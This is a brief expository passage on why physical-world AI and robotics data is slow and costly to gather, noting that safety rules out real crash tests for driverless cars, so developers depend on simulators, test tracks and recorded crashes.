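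Experiments also take time. A furnace may need hours to heat a sample, and a robot has to finish one attempt before it starts the next, whereas a developer can copy a web page in an instant. Running many machines in parallel helps but costs more. Safety also limits what developers can test. A robot can break eggs to learn how hard to grip them, but a driverless car can't cause crashes on public roads to learn about collisions. For collision data, developers will still depend on simulators, test tracks and the few crashes that someone recorded.
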